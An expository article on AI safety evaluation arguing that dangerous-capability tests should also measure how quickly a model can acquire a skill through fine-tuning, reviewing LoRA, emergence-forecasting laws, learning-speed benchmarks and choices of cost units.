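# Measuring how quickly an AI model can learn new scientific skills from a little fine-tuning

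## What a capability test records and what fine-tuning changes

In AI safety research, acquisition speed measures how little data, computing or money a model needs to reach a stated score on a task through further training. Most tests for dangerous abilities instead measure present capability, which is what the model can do without further training. A model that fails a set of chemistry questions today might pass them after an afternoon of extra training, or might need months of it, and its failing score would be the same in either case. This is the reason for the proposal to measure both, especially in the sciences, where a harmless skill may share much of its knowledge with a dangerous one.

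### How a model learns

A language model is a network of simple calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Large models have billions of weights, and some have a trillion. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the developer feeds the network huge amounts of text and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Loss measures how badly it predicts. For a single token, the loss in bits is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of one eighth gives a loss of three bits. At each training step, a program works out which way to move every weight to lower the average loss, moves them all a little, and goes on to the next batch of text.

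Training a leading AI system from scratch takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Improving the system later on a particular task can cost far less, and there are three main ways to do so.

The lightest method is to put examples in the prompt. A user shows the model five solved problems, asks for the sixth, and often gets a better answer than without the examples. Researchers call this in-context learning, although the model's weights don't change and the gain disappears when the prompt is removed. The results are also erratic. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enzymatic Reaction Prediction and Characterization* (Di Fruscia and Weber, 2025) cites earlier work in which slight changes to a prompt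 moved a model's performance from barely above chance to nearly the best published result.

Supervised fine-tuning changes a model's weights. It uses the same procedure as pretraining, but on a much smaller, chosen set of examples with the right answers attached. Google Cloud, which sells fine-tuning for its Gemini models, describes it as adjusting the weights to minimise the difference between the model's predictions and the actual labels. The examples may come from human experts or from a stronger model, in which case the method is called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. In the research that Di Fruscia and Weber review, fine-tuning outperformed in-context learning when the models were of similar size, and its lead grew with the amount of training data.

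In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model doesn't need a worked answer to copy. The method suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result.

### Why fine-tuning has become cheap

Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, is awkward for a large model. The computer must hold all the weights and several further numbers for each of them, and the outcome is another model of the same size to store. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left the original weights frozen and trained a small correction beside them. For a table of weights W with n rows and m columns, the adapted table is

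W' = W + AB

where A has n rows and r columns, B has r rows and m columns, and r, the rank, is a small number. Training touches only A and B. In GPT-3, the largest model in that work, a typical table had 12,288 rows and as many columns, about 151 million numbers. At rank 4, A and B together hold 98,304.

Hu and colleagues applied LoRA to some of GPT-3's tables of weights, which cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and the size of the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. LoRA reduces computation by less, because the whole model still has to run on every example. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* puts LoRA's computation at about 67% of what full fine-tuning uses. LoRA mainly lowers the amount of hardware someone must own or rent to start.

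Studies disagree about whether LoRA teaches a model as well as full fine-tuning. The fullest comparison here is *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines Lab, a company that sells fine-tuning and so has an interest in the answer. It varied the rank from 1 to 512 and found that on small and medium datasets LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning and reached the same final performance. Low-rank runs fell behind only once the correction had, in effect, run out of capacity. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that are less favourable to LoRA. On code and mathematics, ranks of 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning, and rank 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning (training on requests paired with good responses) but not for continued pretraining. Dataset size explains some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. For the small datasets that matter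 to acquisition speed, LoRA looks like a fair stand-in for full fine-tuning, though it may make technical material seem harder to learn than it is.

Reinforcement learning needs even fewer adjustable numbers. Thinking Machines Lab matched full fine-tuning with a rank-1 correction, and its researchers offer an explanation from information theory. A worked solution carries information in each of its tokens, while a pass or fail carries roughly one bit for the whole attempt. In one of their experiments, about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supplied at most 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 correction had some 3 million adjustable numbers. A thousand examples can therefore supply very different amounts of information under the two methods, so a claim about how few examples a model needed is hard to interpret without knowing the method.

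### What a dangerous-capability test measures

A dangerous-capability test uses something testers can score as a proxy for a danger, such as a model helping someone make a weapon. Usually this is a set of questions, but sometimes it is a longer task, such as breaking into a practice computer network. The testers count the model's successes and often compare the total with human experts' results on the same material. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards.

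For biology, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) recommends a warning line with several parts, including the experts' score of 60.5% on WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge; expert-level performance, provisionally 80%, on a scientific prediction task; and a minimum rate of refusing harmful requests. Experts score only 43.3% on the chemistry part of WMDP, so a model could evidently beat them on the test without being able to do their work.

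What a model is compared with matters as much as the test questions. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that most developers' frameworks compare a new model with existing AI models, not with what people can do without AI. Each release then raises the baseline for the next, so a long series of small increases can pass without objection. Many frameworks also don't make clear whether they rate the model alone or the model as used by a particular user, and a novice and an expert may get very different results from it.

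Even a well-chosen test scores only one version of a model, prompted in one way. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on five harmless datasets, with four LoRA settings for each, and tested every model after each of five passes through the data. Accuracy on the trained task rose throughout for nearly all of them, so tests after the first and fifth passes would measure noticeably different models. Harmful answers generally became more common over the first two passes, then less common.

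Some of that movement was measurement error. Models trained on multiple-choice questions began to answer safety questions with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these answers as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that using a different judge or question set could change the conclusion.

Elicitation means bringing out an ability that a model already has but does not show. The tests in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* used little elicitation, and the accompanying analysis acknowledges that models close to a threshold might turn out to exceed it with more effort. Some developers promise to do more. One safety policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning and the use of software tools as ways to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". The assessors gave the policy half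 marks on this point because the developer had not shown that its efforts would match those of someone intending harm.

Test scores can also overstate how useful a model is in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which models often do better in controlled tests than in real work, partly because some of them were trained on the test questions. The same score may also understate what a model could do after a little more training, and correcting one error does not correct the other.

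### Who can train a model further

A model's developer can always fine-tune it. Whether outsiders can depends on how much access the developer gives them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a scale of access from models nobody outside can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to models whose weights, code and training data are all free to download. Outsiders can start fine-tuning about halfway along the scale, where a company keeps the weights on its own machines but lets customers send in training data.

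That kind of access to closed models is shrinking, at least at OpenAI. According to the company's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used its self-serve fine-tuning have been unable to start since May 7, 2026, and existing customers will be unable to create new jobs from January 6, 2027. Microsoft still offers reinforcement fine-tuning of OpenAI's o4-mini, and of GPT-5 by invitation, but automatically pauses a job once it has cost $5,000.

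For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the trend is the opposite. In December 2025, Thinking Machines Lab opened a paid fine-tuning service to everyone (*Tinker*, 2025). Customers supply the data and a few lines of code, and the company runs the hardware. *One Year of Tinker* (2026), also from the company, reports that by October 2026 the service offered models ranging from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

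A company that hosts the training can, at least in principle, inspect the data, refuse a customer or stop a job. Nobody has that control over a person who has a downloaded copy of the model and enough computing power of their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also stresses that release is irreversible, because copies remain after a website takes a model down. Theft of a closed model would have a similar effect, although according to the report there were no confirmed public cases as of December 2025.

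### Acquisition speed, present capability and the ceiling

S(c) is a model's score on a task after an amount c of training on that task. Present capability is S(0). The training to threshold is the smallest c at which S(c) reaches a chosen score, and acquisition speed is high when that amount is small. The ceiling is the highest score the model would reach with unlimited training.

Suppose two models are equally capable now, both scoring 40% on a set of questions about reading spectra. The first reaches 70% after 300 worked examples, while the second needs 6,000, so the first learns twenty times faster by number of examples. The second might still have a higher ceiling, finishing at 90% while the first levels off at 80%. A test before training shows neither difference, and a test after very long training shows only the difference in ceilings.

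In practice the three often move together. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), reported Thinking Machines Lab's comparison of two generations of its own models. On an investment-analysis task, Inkling 2 Small needed 75 steps of reinforcement learning to reach the level its predecessor had reached after 200, and it ended higher. It also started out stronger, scoring 31 against its predecessor's 13 on a general index of ability. The comparison covers only one task, chosen by the seller, and doesn't show how much of the faster learning a tester could have predicted from the better starting point.

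Which of two models ranks higher can also depend on whether fine-tuning is measured in training steps, examples, computing or money, since a step takes more computing on a bigger model. Money may be the easiest measure to understand. In another of the company's demonstrations that 智东西 describes, Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a much smaller open model by itself, preparing the data and correcting its own mistakes, in 4 hours and 17 minutes for $426. The smaller model's prediction error on unseen data fell by about 15%.

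An acquisition speed is also hard to interpret without the target score. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, loss fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps as long as the LoRA correction had enough capacity, so L = a − b log c, where L is the loss and c is the number of steps. Reaching a given loss then takes c = exp((a − L)/b) steps, and each further improvement of the same size multiplies the number of steps by the same factor. Going from 100 steps to 200 lowers the loss as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. How quickly a model seems to learn can therefore depend on how demanding the target is.

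*Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) addresses the related theoretical question of how many samples LoRA needs to reach a target excess risk, which is the error above the best achievable. It cites an earlier result for a randomised variant of LoRA that bounds the excess risk by roughly √(rd/n), for rank r, table width d and n examples. By this bound, about rd/ε² examples are enough to reduce the excess risk to ε, and halving it takes four times as many. The bound has no term for the model's prior knowledge of the subject, which is what would make one model learn faster than another of the same size, so the effect of that knowledge has to be measured by an experiment on the model itself.

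## The argument for testing how fast a model learns

The argument for measuring acquisition speed alongside present capability has four premises.

1. Safety decisions, such as whether to release a model, concern what it may become afterwards as well as what it is now.
2. Models with equal scores today can need very unequal amounts of training to improve.
3. Testers can estimate those amounts beforehand.
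4. Some of them are within reach of people who could not build a model themselves.

All four have to hold. If models with equal scores always needed equal amounts of training to learn a new skill, the ordinary score would be enough to compare them. If nobody could estimate how much training a skill takes until someone had done it, the estimate would come too late to affect the decision to release a model. And if further training cost about as much as pretraining, anyone who could afford it could train a model from scratch and would gain little from using someone else's.

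Two models, A and B, could both score 25%, the same as guessing, on a harmless geology test with four choices per question. After fine-tuning on worked geology questions, A might reach 60% with 200 examples, while B needs 20,000. If a geologist charges $5 to write and check each example, the data costs $1,000 for A and $100,000 for B. A score at the level of guessing shows only that a model's ability is below what the test can detect, and it could be just below or far below. This is a problem for safety testing, where testers treat a low score as reassuring.

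### What a model may become

The first premise is clearest for open-weight models, whose release nobody can undo. It is weaker for a model that stays on its developer's machines, at least until someone steals it or a policy change lets others fine-tune it.

In *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave every model the same fine-tuning for a benchmark before testing it. They say direct testing is useful for judging a model that is ready to deploy, while testing after training shows what the model could achieve once adapted.

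A sceptic can accept all this and still think learning curves are unnecessary, because a developer could fine-tune the model as hard as possible, test the strongest version and base the decision on that result. OpenAI did roughly this with its open-weight gpt-oss models. If a developer can show that the strongest version is still far from dangerous, it doesn't matter how quickly the model learned, and no further measurement is needed.

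This is hard to show, though. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judges that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and fine-tuning adds many more choices that a tester can get wrong. Vishnubhotla and colleagues call the number of training settings a key barrier to meaningful evaluation, and recommend choosing a capability goal first and comparing models against it. Luo, Long and colleagues (2026), in *TuneAhead*, point out that careless fine-tuning can even make a model worse. If the "strongest version" performs poorly, the cause may therefore be the tester's settings more than the model's limits.

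Suppose instead that the strongest version does well. The testers fine-tune A and B on 50,000 geology examples and both finish at 70%. The worst-case results match, as the original scores did, so they too fail to show the hundredfold difference in cost. That difference determines whether safeguards must hold against a few well-funded organisations or against anyone with $1,000. Scoring the versions saved during training would give a learning curve for little extra work, but only a rough one, because a training run planned for 50,000 examples is not the best way to use the first 200.

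### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire one is much older than language models. The psychologist Raymond Cattell's 1971 theory separated crystallised intelligence, roughly what a person has learned, from fluid intelligence, the capacity to deal with something new. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) applied the same distinction to AI. A person who plays chess well must have learned it using abilities that are useful for other things too, but a chess program needn't have such abilities, because its developers can give it as much skill as they like through training data or built-in knowledge.

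Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two systems begin with similar knowledge and get equal practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. His formal version separates an "intelligent system", which takes in experience, from the "skill programs" it generates, each a fixed version of its ability at one task. For a neural network that plays a game, the training algorithm is part of the intelligent system and the trained network is a skill program. In these terms, a dangerous-capability test scores a skill program, while fine-tuning a released model restarts the process that generates skill programs.

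Chollet did not claim that his definition was the only correct one, and others have doubts about it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's ARC tests, which use abstract puzzles, may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle.

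The safety argument doesn't depend on what intelligence is, so it doesn't require settling this dispute. It also leaves out part of the definition. Chollet discounts prior knowledge in order to compare learners fairly, which a safety tester isn't trying to do. If A needs only 200 examples because its pretraining data included thousands of geology papers, while B is the better learner but was trained on none, A is still the model that someone can teach geology with little fine-tuning. Acquisition speed reflects both learning ability and relevant knowledge, so it can vary by subject within one model.

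### Equal scores and unequal gains

*EvaLearn* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows most directly that models with equal starting scores can improve by different amounts. The team wrote 648 problems of six types and arranged them in 182 sequences of seven. Each sequence contained only one type of problem, and each problem appeared in about two sequences on average. Nine models first answered each problem on its own, then worked through the sequences in order. Before each new problem in a sequence, the prompt included the earlier problems, the model's answers and comments on those answers from a judge, which was another AI model with a human-written marking guide.

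To measure learning speed, Dou and colleagues took the share of sequences in which a model solved the problem at position m, for m from 1 to 7, and fitted a straight line:

accuracy at position m = k·m + b

The slope k is the average gain from one position to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the steepest overall slope, 2.08 percentage points per position, or about 12 points from the first problem to the seventh.

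| Model | Separate problems (%) | In sequence, with feedback (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro | 57.1 | 51.6 | −5.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.7 | 46.4 | −9.3 |
| o3-mini | 54.3 | 64.8 | +10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.5 | 41.5 | −2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.6 | 32.7 | +0.1 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 31.3 | 31.2 | −0.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 31.2 | 37.4 | +6.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.4 | 35.6 | +7.2 |
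| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.8 | 25.5 | +1.7 |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini started less than two points apart and finished more than 18 apart. On sequential reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking and GPT-4o both scored 31.7% on separate problems, but with feedback Claude gained 14.5 points and GPT-4o gained 0.5. On mathematics, GPT-4o gained more than Claude, 18.0 points compared with 11.3. Each comparison uses only 60 problems, so the exact gaps are not very reliable, but the pattern recurs across the table.

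A bigger reservation is that the models learned from the prompt and were never fine-tuned. DeepSeek-R1's decline may mean that a long prompt interfered with its performance, which tells a tester little about how training would affect it. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of learning directly. Three examples in the prompt improved a model as much as fine-tuning on 5,000 did. With more data, fine-tuning kept improving the model, while in-context learning peaked and then declined, sharply so beyond about 900 examples. A model's in-context learning curve is evidently a poor substitute for its fine-tuning curve.

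Newer models have replaced all nine in the table, and two benchmarks from 2026 test how fast their successors learn. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 20 text games with hidden rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard does not. Such rules keep a model from relying on what it has read, which deals with Chollet's worry about prior knowledge. The models played each game five or ten times and could use their earlier attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0, and improved by 23.0 points from early attempts to late ones. Qwen 3.8 Max averaged 51.1 but improved slightly more, by 25.2 points. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same average, 39.9 and 41.1, and improved by 10.7 and 14.5 points respectively.

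The measurement depends partly on the software the model runs in. GPT-5.6 Sol's gain rose from 14.5 to 22.2 when it ran inside OpenAI's Codex instead of OpenCode, a bigger difference than the one between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3. Speed at learning a particular test can also differ from speed at learning a skill. In a separate comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 learned fastest of seven models when the game stayed the same, but came second to last when the characters or layout changed and the underlying rule did not.

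ByteDance Seed, a laboratory that took part in EvaLearn, built the other benchmark, *EdgeBench* (2026). It has 134 long tasks, 39 of them in science and machine learning. An agent works on each task for 12 hours or more and gets feedback on what it submits. To compare learning speeds, the researchers picked 18 tasks on which different models' first attempts had similar scores, averaging about 7 points out of 100, and measured how much each model improved over two hours. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, improved about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, from September 2025.

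Some of this could be luck, since an agent that keeps trying will sometimes find a better answer. To check, the researchers compared one continuous 12-hour run of Claude Opus 4.8 with six fresh two-hour runs on each of 17 tasks. The continuous run averaged 43.0 and the best of the six fresh runs averaged 36.1, so accumulated experience added about 7 points beyond what repeated tries achieved.

Neither benchmark changes a model's weights. The most striking evidence on fine-tuning comes from *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which tested copies of OLMo-1B, a small open model with about a billion weights, taken from different points in its pretraining. Copies pretrained on more text scored better before fine-tuning. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored 2% to 3% worse than the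 copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and no better than one pretrained on 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues think longer pretraining makes the weights more sensitive, so that an equally large change to them destroys more of what the model had learned. They saw no such reversal in a model with 7 billion weights. The experiment also compares scores after a fixed amount of training and does not count the examples needed to reach a target. Still, it shows that a model can score higher than another before fine-tuning and lower after the same fine-tuning.

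### Whether learning speed is general ability under another name

Models that learn faster may simply be better overall. If so, a tester could infer learning speed from any broad benchmark instead of measuring it directly. Quite a lot of evidence supports this. In EdgeBench, the fast learners were the newer models, which are better at nearly everything. Hu, Lian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models of three sizes on the same mathematics lessons, and the larger ones gained more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt found that benchmarks which rank models differently agree much more once every model has had the same preparation, as we would expect if a single underlying quality determined how well models can do after training.

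Correlations across models don't settle whether learning speed needs its own test. In LearnArena, a benchmark by Hu, Lian and colleagues, ten models play eight games against a fixed opponent. Each model gets a summary of the rules, advice from the opponent and a record of its own past games. The models' ranking correlated at 0.66 with their ranking on MMLU, a broad exam, and at close to zero with their ranking on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. But LearnArena measures how often a model wins, which depends on the skill it already had as well as on what it learned.

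In the EvaLearn table above, the rank correlation between a model's score on separate problems and its gain is about −0.57, so stronger models tended to gain less. In Learn2Play Bench, the correlation between average score and gain is about +0.82. Some of this difference comes from how each benchmark defines its measures. EvaLearn calculates gain by subtracting the score on separate problems, so a lucky score on those problems makes the gain look smaller. Learn2Play's average includes later attempts, so a large gain raises the average. The true relation among current models is probably positive but weaker than 0.82.

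Even if general ability correlated strongly with learning speed, a safety tester would still have to judge a single model, which could be an exception. General ability also can't explain why GPT-4o learned mathematics faster than Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking but sequential reasoning more slowly. These differences presumably come from what each model was trained on. A broad benchmark therefore gives a first guess at learning speed, and when that guess is near a threshold, it is worth measuring learning speed in the subject of concern.

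### Estimating the cost beforehand

The most direct way to find out how much training a model needs to learn something is to train it. The developer has the model before anyone else and can fine-tune it on a few hundred harmless examples. Forecasting becomes necessary when the full training would be too expensive, or when the model doesn't exist yet.

The best-known forecasting method dates from 2024. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied emergent abilities, on which models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain strength and then start to improve. They found that fine-tuning on a task moves this starting point towards weaker models, and that more data moves it further. They described a model by its pretraining loss L, which is lower for stronger models, and its score on a task by

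score = s · max(E − L, 0) + g

Here g is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the ability appears and s is how steeply the score rises after that. Fine-tuning raises E, so models with higher losses get over the line. For D examples of fine-tuning data,

E(D) = k log(D)^a + C

with constants k, a and C to fit for each task. Snell and colleagues called this an emergence law.

They fit it using copies of the 3-billion-weight OpenLLaMA model saved at intervals during pretraining. They fine-tuned each copy on subsets of the data, the smallest often a few hundred examples. Then they set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which a model should show the ability without fine-tuning. They checked the prediction against versions with 7 and 13 billion weights, which they had not used in the fit.

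The predictions fell within 0.1 nats of it on all four benchmarks (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). To find how far ahead the method works, Snell and colleagues left out more and more of the stronger copies. They could still predict success on MMLU using only models trained with 4.3 times less computing than the first model to show it, compared with 3.9 times less for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA (a test of judging grammar) and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. They contrast this with OpenAI's predictions across a thousandfold difference in computing, which were for abilities already above the level of guessing. They also forecast that LLaMA 2, a Meta model family, would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at around 325 billion weights, but they could not check this because the largest version had 70 billion.

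A safety tester would want to run the law in the other direction, from a given model to the data it needs. Setting E(D) equal to L and solving gives

D = exp(((L − C)/k)^(1/a))

which is the number of examples at which a model with loss L starts to rise above guessing. With a = 1 and k = 0.1, chosen only for illustration, a difference of 0.46 nats between two models means a hundredfold difference in examples. That is the gap between A and B, and both would still score 25% before training. Snell and colleagues did not test the law for this use, and it locates only the beginning of improvement, so the cost of reaching 60% would be higher.

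Their results also bear on whether the amount of fine-tuning a model needs to learn a skill simply reflects its general ability. Models of all three sizes behaved alike when their pretraining losses were equal, so within this family general ability did determine that amount. But the choice of pretraining text also had its own effect. A second OpenLLaMA series, which differed from the first only in its pretraining text, showed its abilities earlier on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, even when Snell and colleagues compared the two series by their loss on the same outside text.

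Later work has confirmed the central observation but given less support to the forecasts. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) fine-tuned every model they compared on the same task-relevant data and found that sudden emergence largely vanished. A chart from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems shows that, after this adjustment, accuracy on MMLU starts to rise at much smaller model sizes, and old and new models follow the same curve. Some of the newer models' apparent lead had come from practice on similar questions, so models with different scores can also have equal potential.

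*Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* extended the emergence law to SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, using models with 8 and 14 billion weights. Fine-tuning raised the success rate from 5% to as much as 44%, and the fitted curves matched the results closely. However, a close match on small models is weaker evidence than a correct forecast about a larger one. In November 2026, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still reported that the law could make predictions only for models trained with up to four times as much computing.

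Chance may limit how much further anyone can extend such predictions. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined ten training runs at each size of the Pythia models, identical except for their random starting points. The same ability appeared at different times in different runs, though earlier on average in larger models. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, also question whether abilities switch on at a particular scale. A law fitted to copies from a single run, as Snell and colleagues' was, can't account for differences between runs.

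Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, forecast when individual runs of small models would gain an ability by watching for an internal sign that precedes it. The sign appeared after about 84% of the training steps it took for the ability to emerge. This warning is usable but late, and it requires knowing which sign to look for.

For fine-tuning an existing model, the case that matters most here, short trials seem to work better. Luo and colleagues predicted the final results of more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs by combining a description of the training data with measurements from a brief standard trial run. This worked better than extending the early part of the learning curve, though all the runs used one model with 7 billion weights. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) covers more models and sorts fine-tuning tasks into three regimes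 of predictability, so a tester can't assume that every skill will be equally easy to forecast. A tester would most like help choosing between same-sized models with similar scores. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* that the usual pretraining measures track performance well across models of different sizes, but that their value for choosing between models of the same size is unclear.

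EdgeBench offers a further caution about single skills. Averaged over all 134 tasks, an agent's best score after time t closely followed

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time taken to reach half of it and β sets the steepness. Curves fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest of the 12 to within about a point. Individual tasks were far less orderly, with long stalls, sudden jumps and occasional reversals. A safety tester usually cares about one narrow skill, and there the smooth average is not much use. The premise that testers can estimate learning costs beforehand therefore holds for small budgets, where they can run the training and look, and gets shakier with every step beyond what they have run.

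### From ordinary benchmarks to hazardous skills

Nobody in these experiments taught a model anything dangerous, and a model might learn geology quickly but a weapons-related skill slowly. The developer may have filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data, so the model could need much more fine-tuning to learn a hazardous skill than a related harmless one. Some of the necessary knowledge may also be practical know-how that nobody has written down.

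*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) shows how using benign questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones can mislead. It estimates a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying its willingness to answer dangerous questions by its accuracy on benign ones. The paper acknowledges that this estimate will be too high if the model is less accurate on the dangerous questions than on the benign ones.

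An error in that direction is at least on the side of caution. The opposite error is also possible, because a model could have learned more of the hazardous subject than of the harmless one that the testers chose to represent it. EvaLearn gives reason to take this seriously, because it found that learning varied so much by task. DeepSeek-R1 gained 2.6 points on summarising and lost 12.1 on logic, so a single number for how fast it learns would have been wrong about both.

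The best response is to choose a harmless skill that draws on the same knowledge and methods as the hazardous one, and to check how much training on one improves the other. Authorised testers could also measure a few hazardous skills directly, under controls, to see whether the results correlate with those for the harmless skills. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share, which limits how much of that work can be public.

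This objection also partly conflicts with the suspicion that learning speed is only general ability, so a critic can't press both at full strength. If a model's general ability determines how fast it learns every subject, then geology is a fair guide to hazardous skills, unless filtering has interfered. If speed depends on the subject, geology may be a poor guide, but so is a broad benchmark, and a tester learns something new by measuring speed in a nearby subject.

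### Costs within reach

The last premise is easiest to defend in terms of money. Even for B, the slow learner, the 20,000 geology examples would cost less than a thousandth as much as pretraining a leading model, and the computing can be cheap too. Almost any fine-tuning costs less than building a model, so it is more useful to ask who can afford it.

The main obstacle, however, may be expertise rather than money. Writing 200 correct worked problems requires knowing the subject. Someone who doesn't know it must get the problems elsewhere and has no good way to tell whether the finished model is right. A fast-learning model would then be more useful to people who have some expertise and want more than to complete beginners. It is uncertain how long that will remain true, because models have begun to prepare training data for one another.

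Examples also differ in how much they teach, which is one reason to measure a model's learning in bits, as excess description length does. Two hundred geology questions from a specialist cost much more than the same number from a first-year student. A figure for cost to threshold is therefore most informative when reported with a description of the examples and who could produce them.

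## How acquisition speed is measured

A tester draws a learning curve by fine-tuning a model on increasing amounts of data and plotting its score or loss on fresh questions against the amount of data used. Most measures of learning speed summarise that curve in a single number. The choice of summary can change how the same models rank, and so can the choice of units on the horizontal axis.

### Reading a learning curve

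Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) compared the main summaries in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. They trained a small new network on top of fixed representations, the lists of numbers that a trained network computes from its input. This is more limited than fine-tuning but gives the same kind of curve. One task was to recognise handwritten digits from raw pixels, from the representation of a network trained on photographs, or from the output of an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress images) trained on the digits.

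| | Photograph network | Raw pixels | Digit autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after 60 examples | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| Loss after 31,936 examples | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 | 3,395 | 31,936 | more than 31,936 |

The easiest measure is the score after a fixed number of examples, but the ranking can depend on the number chosen. Of the three models compared, the autoencoder ranked first with 60 examples, when all three still performed poorly, and last with 31,936.

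Cost to threshold fixes the loss instead and finds the smallest amount of training that reaches it:

n(ε) = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

Here L(n) is the loss after n examples and ε is the target. With only 60 examples, the result for all three would be "more than 60", which is accurate but doesn't rank them. The difficulty is choosing ε. For research, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on all the data and using its loss as the target, so that the target is known to be achievable. A safety tester would more naturally derive ε from a capability threshold.

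A slope is the rise in score for each further unit of training, as in EvaLearn. Because learning curves flatten, a slope means little without the formula behind it. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, pretrained eight small models on the same Wikipedia text and counted the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as an aircraft and its manufacturer. They modelled the chance of recalling a fact after x such sentences as

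F(x) = 1 − L₀ − x₀/(1 + x)^α

where L₀ and x₀ are the same for every model and α is specific to each. The fitted values of α ran from 0.084 to 0.120, which looks like a modest difference. But with the fitted L₀ = 0 and x₀ = 0.88, a model with the lowest α needs about 840 sentences for a 50% chance of recall, while one with the highest needs about 110. Christoph and colleagues fitted a curve instead of looking for the moment when a model learns a fact, because a model may answer correctly at one point in training and wrongly later.

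The area under a loss curve reflects the whole course of training, but it depends on where the curve ends. Whitney and colleagues compared three layers of ELMo, an early language model, on identifying parts of speech. The lowest layer had the smallest area after 461 examples and the largest after 474,838.

### Examples, tokens, steps, computing and money

Suppose model C has 8 billion weights and needs 2,000 worked examples to reach a target, while model D has 70 billion weights and needs 500. Each example is 500 tokens long, and each model sees it once. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or 4.8 × 10¹⁶ operations for C and 1.05 × 10¹⁷ for D. D needs a quarter as many examples as C but more than twice as much computation, so which model learns faster depends on whether speed is measured in examples or in computation.

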